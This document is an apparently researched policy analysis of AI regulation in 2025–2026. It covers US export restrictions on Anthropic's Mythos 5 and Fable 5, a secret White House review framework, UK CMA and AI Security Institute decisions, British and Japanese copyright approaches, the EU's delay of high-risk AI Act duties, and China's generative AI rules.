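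The old category covered model weights, so it also wouldn't have stopped the engineer in Chicago, who never received any. The administration gave up a clearer way to control the models themselves when it abandoned the category, but the category hadn't given it a ready-made power to decide who could use them.

### Anthropic's models return and OpenAI's wait

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he withdrew the controls on both models on June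 30 after BIS reassessed the "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach people who shouldn't have it. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new filter, although it blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and computing power for government testing. The restriction therefore led to new safety commitments, although Anthropic could have offered some of them without it.

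Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports.

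OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with the order that Anthropic had to obey. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

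### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but didn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

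Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November the White House cyber office was refusing to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

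Critics with very different politics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers need permission in practice even though no law requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knows how to qualify. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement doesn't show that the system is voluntary.

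Testimony by Kessler, the head of BIS, supports that argument. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That gives companies a strong reason to volunteer.

Still, "licensing" overstates what the law requires. A developer can legally refuse to submit a model for review and release it anyway. The government could then send another export letter, but the developer could challenge the letter's legal basis. In one respect developers might prefer formal licensing, because they would know the requirements in advance and could appeal a refusal.

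De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers pre-release review reasonable in principle but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger it. She also proposes a fixed time limit, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific law. Developers would get written reasons and a right to appeal. She points out that the government has long published the performance limits that trigger export controls while keeping its assessment methods secret, so it could classify its tests without classifying the whole process.

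The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors because they don't depend on AI developers for money. Secrecy can also harm competition between companies, because a small developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the government previewed the rules to large companies but largely left out open-source developers.

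### What drove the restrictions?

Security is the reason best supported by the documents. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit Anthropic's models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). The request to OpenAI also rested on security concerns. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

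The evidence for the specific decision is much less clear. Anthropic says less capable models already on the market could find the same software flaws, and the government didn't restrict those models. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had relied on its own evaluation of the risk and pointed to the NIST center as the part of the department that does such work. But Anthropic reports that researchers from the center tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is the center's view, it is hard to see why Commerce needed an emergency order. The government hasn't published an assessment that would settle the matter.

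The government probably also wanted to protect the public from hackers. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order by accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said that officials first asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so a serious failure in those safeguards could justify government action.

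If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. That is a strange result for a measure meant to protect the public. It may reflect the limits of export law, the power the government had available, more than what officials wanted to achieve.

There is less evidence that competition with China drove the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group would copy the model through distillation. If the report is correct, the administration restricted the model partly to protect the American lead. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Competitiveness may better explain why the restriction was short. Rozenshtein thought the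 government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

The remaining explanation is the government's quarrel with Anthropic. The company had tried to stop the military from using its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, and in February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated expelling the company from the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a commentator who suspected that the model hadn't seriously frightened officials and that they were using the law against a company they disliked.

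The request to OpenAI counts against that explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration and had signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Hostility might still explain why Anthropic got an order with a threat of penalties. But if Sacks's account is right, the administration may have treated the companies differently because OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic didn't.

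Whichever motive mattered most, the race argument did not override safety concerns here. Officials strengthened protection against misuse, accepting a setback for a leading American company. But the danger they acted on also threatened national security, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would treat harms to consumers.

### Did the restrictions help China?

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory in developing and selling rival models. A foreign bank that built its software on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a decision in Washington. The bank might reasonably choose a Chinese model with published weights next time, because it could run a copy that no government could switch off remotely.

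The restrictions also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes critics who said the order had "risked America's AI leadership without any real risk to justify it". A cybersecurity researcher calls the order an "own goal" in *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

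The history of export controls gives these critics some support. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, says strict American rules encouraged buyers of technologies such as night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption to look elsewhere. But he also thinks that selling freely lets dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he doesn't believe a technical fix can solve the problem permanently. A single shutdown of less than three weeks probably moved few customers to Chinese suppliers. Repeated shutdowns would do more damage, particularly if customers couldn't predict them.

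Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it better at home without stifling competition. On this view, Washington can have both safety rules and a strong industry, but it must stop relying on export controls in place of domestic regulation.

Defenders of the action have a reasonable case for speed. If a model can help an attacker break into a hospital or a power grid, the government can't wait months for a normal rulemaking. In *The Anthropic episode*, law professor Théodore Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though it may also have been disproportionate. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done something similar, and Anthropic itself wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases.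 But an emergency in June can't explain why the government was still withholding its framework in November.

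## Do agencies in other countries reason the same way?

The Trump administration has made most US decisions on AI since January 2025, and its general dislike of regulation could explain many of them without any competitiveness argument. Britain, the European Union, China and Japan have different leaders and laws, so comparing them with the United States helps separate the argument's influence from the administration's. The comparison is imperfect because these governments also react to US policy, and because some of their changes came from legislatures rather than agencies.

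### Growth and the British competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law in the United Kingdom. On January 21, 2025, the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. Bokkerink officially resigned, but BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reports that ministers forced him out because the CMA hadn't convinced them that it cared enough about growth. Chancellor Rachel Reeves attributed his departure to a "different strategic approach", according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests", Retail Week reported.

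In the UK government's announcement, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds asked regulators for "pro-business decisions that will drive prosperity and growth". He and Chancellor Rachel Reeves wanted investment in the whole economy, for which Britain competes with its allies as much as with its adversaries. Neither of them cited AI or a race with China to justify the change at the CMA.

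Four months later the government set out its priorities for the CMA in the UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025). It called growth the "overriding national priority". It asked the CMA to favor pro-growth and pro-investment measures when choosing investigations and remedies, and to help deliver the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's program for expanding the use of AI. Morgan Lewis' *The 2025 UK Government’s Strategic Steer to the CMA* (2025) summarizes the February draft as also seeking "international competitiveness" in eight favored industries, but the final version has only "competitiveness".

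The steer is not binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* explains, and it applies only where the CMA has discretion. The CMA can therefore consider growth when choosing which companies to investigate and which remedies to prefer, but growth can't make an illegal merger legal. British ministers changed the CMA's leadership and priorities without changing the statute, much as Trump did at the FTC.

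The first AI decision under Gurr concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, on which the CMA had asked for comments in December 2023. On March 5, 2025, six weeks after the change of chair, the CMA announced that the partnership did not qualify for review, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. Its reason was that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI in the way merger law requires. Critics suspected political pressure, but the CMA's head of mergers said the finding was no "clean bill of health" on competition, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The timing makes their suspicion reasonable, but Bokkerink could have relied on the same legal ground.

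#### The CMA and Google's AI search

The CMA's treatment of Google is harder to explain as giving in to concerns about growth. A 2024 law lets the CMA impose conduct requirements on a company with "strategic market status". The CMA gave Google that status in search in October 2025. Publishers complained that Google used their pages to write AI answers to users' questions and gave them too little say over it.

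On June 3, 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features and services without penalizing them in ordinary search results. Google must also explain how it uses the content and credit publishers clearly. During the consultation, Google objected that extending publishers' control to fine-tuning (further training a model for a particular task) could damage its ability to innovate. A technology trade association also accused the CMA of overlooking harm to future innovation in search.

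The CMA extended the control to fine-tuning anyway. In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), it expected the additional cost to be modest and noted that Google no longer thought it would need to build an extra control. Some publishers wanted a stronger remedy that would make Google use separate programs to collect pages for search and for AI, but the CMA rejected this because it would cost much more. The CMA thus treated harm to innovation as a drawback that Google had to demonstrate.

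The steer may have had more influence on what the CMA postponed. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the CMA said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether publishers needed help to get fair terms for their content. It also said the steer would help guide its future decisions.

Later in 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). On November 24, the day Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in Britain, CMA (2026) announced that ordinary consumer protection law applies to such agents. It acknowledged the agents' benefits but offered developers no exemption to attract them. Issuing a public warning is easy for an agency, though, and a better test will be whether the CMA brings a case when an agent misleads its user.

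### From AI safety to AI security

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The government said the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute.

Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls this a significant departure from the institute's original mandate.

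Kyle's department did connect the change to growth. In its press release, DSIT (2025) said the institute's work left Britain ready to "fully realise the benefits of the technology". But in a statement to Parliament, Kyle used growth as a reason for managing risk. He said that none of the prosperity AI could bring was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's remit therefore still included loss of control, but no longer bias.

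The remit lost a safety consideration, but the record doesn't show that competitiveness was the reason. Kyle never argued that studying bias would slow British companies down.

The US center at NIST similarly narrowed its focus four months later, but the two decisions may not be independent. Three days before the British renaming, Britain and the United States both refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. British ministers may have wanted to stay on good terms with a new US administration that disliked the language of AI safety. If so, the shared change of vocabulary is weaker evidence of a general trend than it seems.

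The institute seems to have kept testing models under its new name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It depends on the goodwill of developers, mostly American, so it has a reason not to antagonize them that is unrelated to national leadership.

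By October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew (Taylor, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). That month the government announced measures to protect Britain from increasingly powerful AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), including changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). Only Parliament could give the institute a right to demand access to models.

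### Britain drops its copyright proposal

In December 2024 the British government asked the public how copyright should apply to AI training. British law allows researchers to copy works for data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections, but only for noncommercial purposes. The government preferred to allow such copying for any purpose, including commercial AI training, unless the copyright owner had opted out. One of its aims was to make Britain internationally competitive for AI development.

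Only 3 percent of respondents chose that option, while 81 percent wanted stronger copyright with licenses required in all cases. Many people sent in template answers, so these figures partly reflect how well the creative industries organized. The dispute also held up a data bill in Parliament until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by March 18, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026).

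The UK government met the deadline and abandoned its preference for an opt-out copyright exception for AI. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said it "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The law did not change, because Parliament had never enacted the exception.

Supporters had made the competitiveness argument directly. The IP Federation, which represents companies with large patent and copyright holdings, wanted the exception "without delay" to keep Britain a leading place to invest in AI. Some members of the trade group techUK called the exception the minimum needed to keep up with other countries.

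In UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials examined whether the exception would actually bring AI development to Britain, and they found several reasons for doubt:

- Developers train most large models in other countries, and a British company can do its training abroad too.
- They choose a location partly for its computing power and energy prices, which copyright law doesn't affect.
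- If many owners opted out, developers might not find enough material in Britain to train a large model.
- If few owners opted out, developers would get the material, but authors would struggle to sell something that companies could take for free.

Several AI developers opposed the copyright exception because they wanted one without an opt-out, so the government's compromise had failed to satisfy the industry it was meant to attract. Officials concluded that they had only "limited and uncertain evidence" of how copyright affects AI development and use in Britain, and they weren't sure that changing the law would attract much investment.

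The competitiveness argument failed more clearly in Britain than in any of the other three countries. Political opposition probably mattered most, but officials also found too little evidence that the policy would work. The US Copyright Office had rejected a similar argument mainly because national leadership in AI had little to do with the legal test for fair use. British officials were choosing a policy, so they could consider leadership directly.

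The competitiveness argument had more influence on the British government's decision about imported models. Publishers and other copyright owners wanted British rules to apply to any model sold in Britain, wherever its developer had trained it. The government declined to change the law because some providers might withdraw their models or release them late, which would hurt users and the startups that build on those models. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a British court had held that a model trained abroad could infringe copyright when someone imports it, but only if it contains copies of the works. An appeal was pending when the government published its report.

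### Japan's exception and its limits

In 2018 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the kind of copyright exception the British government had considered. It took effect in January 2019 and lets people use copyrighted works for data analysis, including commercial AI training. Copyright holders cannot opt out. The Diet passed the exception years before ChatGPT was released, to help Japanese companies use large collections of data.

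The exception in Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act covers a use only if its purpose is not to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" expressed in the work, and it excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. It is therefore narrower than American developers sometimes imply by describing Japan as a country where they can train on anything.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright, interpreted these limits in its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). The exception very likely applies if a company trains an image model on millions of pictures to teach it what cats look like. If the company then trains the model further on one illustrator's drawings to reproduce what is distinctive in them, enjoyment is one of the purposes and the company needs permission. Copying only a general style is different, because copyright doesn't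 protect style.

The agency also considered databases sold for AI training. If the owner blocks automated copying, a developer who gets around the block to avoid paying may be causing unreasonable harm. The agency's interpretation is guidance, so Japanese courts can disagree with it. The Diet wrote the generous rule to encourage innovation, and the agency then emphasized its protections for authors.

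### Europe delays its high-risk rules

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and partly blamed complicated regulation. The omnibus was part of the resulting effort to simplify EU law, which had reached its seventh package by then (Heuking, 2026).

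There was also the practical reason that Europe's standards bodies were late and several national governments hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. The Act states goals in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to tell companies how to meet them. For example, the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure it. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without standards, a small company would have had to interpret the law itself and risk a fine for getting it wrong.

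The Commission wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on final deadlines if they were not. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, replaced this with fixed dates and adopted the law in the summer of 2026. The duties for sensitive uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a delay of one year.

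EU legislators give their legal reasons for the delay in the recitals, or opening paragraphs, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They cite the late standards, the missing authorities and the cost of complying without them, and don't mention China or falling behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) similarly describes the change as giving companies more time.

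Late standards would probably have forced some delay even if Draghi had never written his report, but they don't explain the new law's other changes. Legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps to determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. They also relaxed the 2024 law's requirement that companies ensure staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding. Legislators explained this change partly by the burden on smaller companies, a reason closer to the competitiveness agenda.

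The European Union says it simplified the rules without reducing protection. That is doubtful for people affected by systems sold before the new dates. If a provider puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the high-risk duties take effect without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original law had a similar exemption, but the delay lets more systems qualify, and some can stay exempt for years.

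In the same law, legislators added a ban that the Commission hadn't proposed. It covers AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the provider hasn't installed reasonable safeguards. The ban creates new costs for developers, although the law was meant to reduce their burden. Legislators considered these harms too serious to leave for a later reform, so they did not decide everything on competitiveness grounds, even in the EU's simplification program.

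The delay meets the first two parts of the test for displacement, since the duties protect people and now start later. It only partly meets the third, because competitiveness explains why the Commission was revising its laws, but the recitals give late standards as the reason for the new dates. The delay was also a legislative decision, and a European agency facing the original deadline could not have announced that it would ignore the law, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule.

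### China's draft and final rules

Chinese officials have faced the same conflict from the other side of the supposed AI race. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published unusually strict draft rules for generative AI. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) followed in July and took effect on August 15.

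| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Those offering services to the public in China, with an exemption for research and internal use | Narrowed |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability | Weakened |
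| Quality of training data | Providers must guarantee that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Weakened |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it, delete it, correct the model and report to the authorities | Deadline removed |
| Security assessment before launch | All services for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people | Narrowed |
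| Users' real identities | Providers must collect them | No separate requirement | Dropped |
| Excessive use | Protect all users | Protect minors | Narrowed |
| Discrimination | Take measures to prevent it | Take effective measures to prevent it | Kept |
| Politically forbidden content | Banned | Banned | Kept |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 | None of its own; penalties under other laws | Dropped |
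| Support for the industry | Brief | Includes shared computing power and public training data | Expanded |

Both documents are agency rules, not statutes. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, including the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. The seven agencies added a principle of giving equal weight to development and security. They also added a citation to a law on scientific and technological progress, which gave them a clearer legal basis for promoting the industry.

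The agencies weakened protections against false information and overuse while adding language about innovation, so this is a plausible case of displacement. But the rules don't mention the United States or a race, and part of the draft was impossible to obey because nobody knew how to build a language model that was always accurate. The agencies would have had to change that clause even if no foreign company had been ahead. A developer could meet the new requirement by showing that it made a serious effort.

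Narrowing the security assessment also changed less in practice than on paper, because officials treat most public chatbots as able to influence opinion. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The agencies put political control ahead of competitiveness when they kept the ban on content that threatens the Communist Party's rule, although checking for it is expensive and can make a chatbot less useful.

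#### What China has tightened since

Chinese regulators have since made several of the duties more specific. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee told developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it was illegal or harmful, and to test models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Since September 2025, CAC rules have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and others hidden in the file.

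In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Under the draft, providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over if a user threatened suicide. The draft would also extend protection against overuse to adults again, after the CAC narrowed it to minors in 2023.

China's legislature has moved more slowly than its agencies. The cabinet planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but dropped the specific bill from its 2025 plan. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to support AI research and computing infrastructure and call for better monitoring of AI risks.

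On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The announcement is not binding, and an earlier plan for an AI law did not lead to one. But the commission is responsible for economic growth, and it was one of the six bodies that joined the CAC in softening the 2023 rules.

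Since 2023, a company launching a public chatbot in China has needed a government security assessment, while the United States has relied mainly on voluntary testing. This difference weakens a common American argument against safeguards, that Chinese developers face none and will overtake any developer that does. The argument is stronger when applied to safeguards against dangers such as loss of control, because the Chinese assessment has focused on the content chatbots produce for the public.
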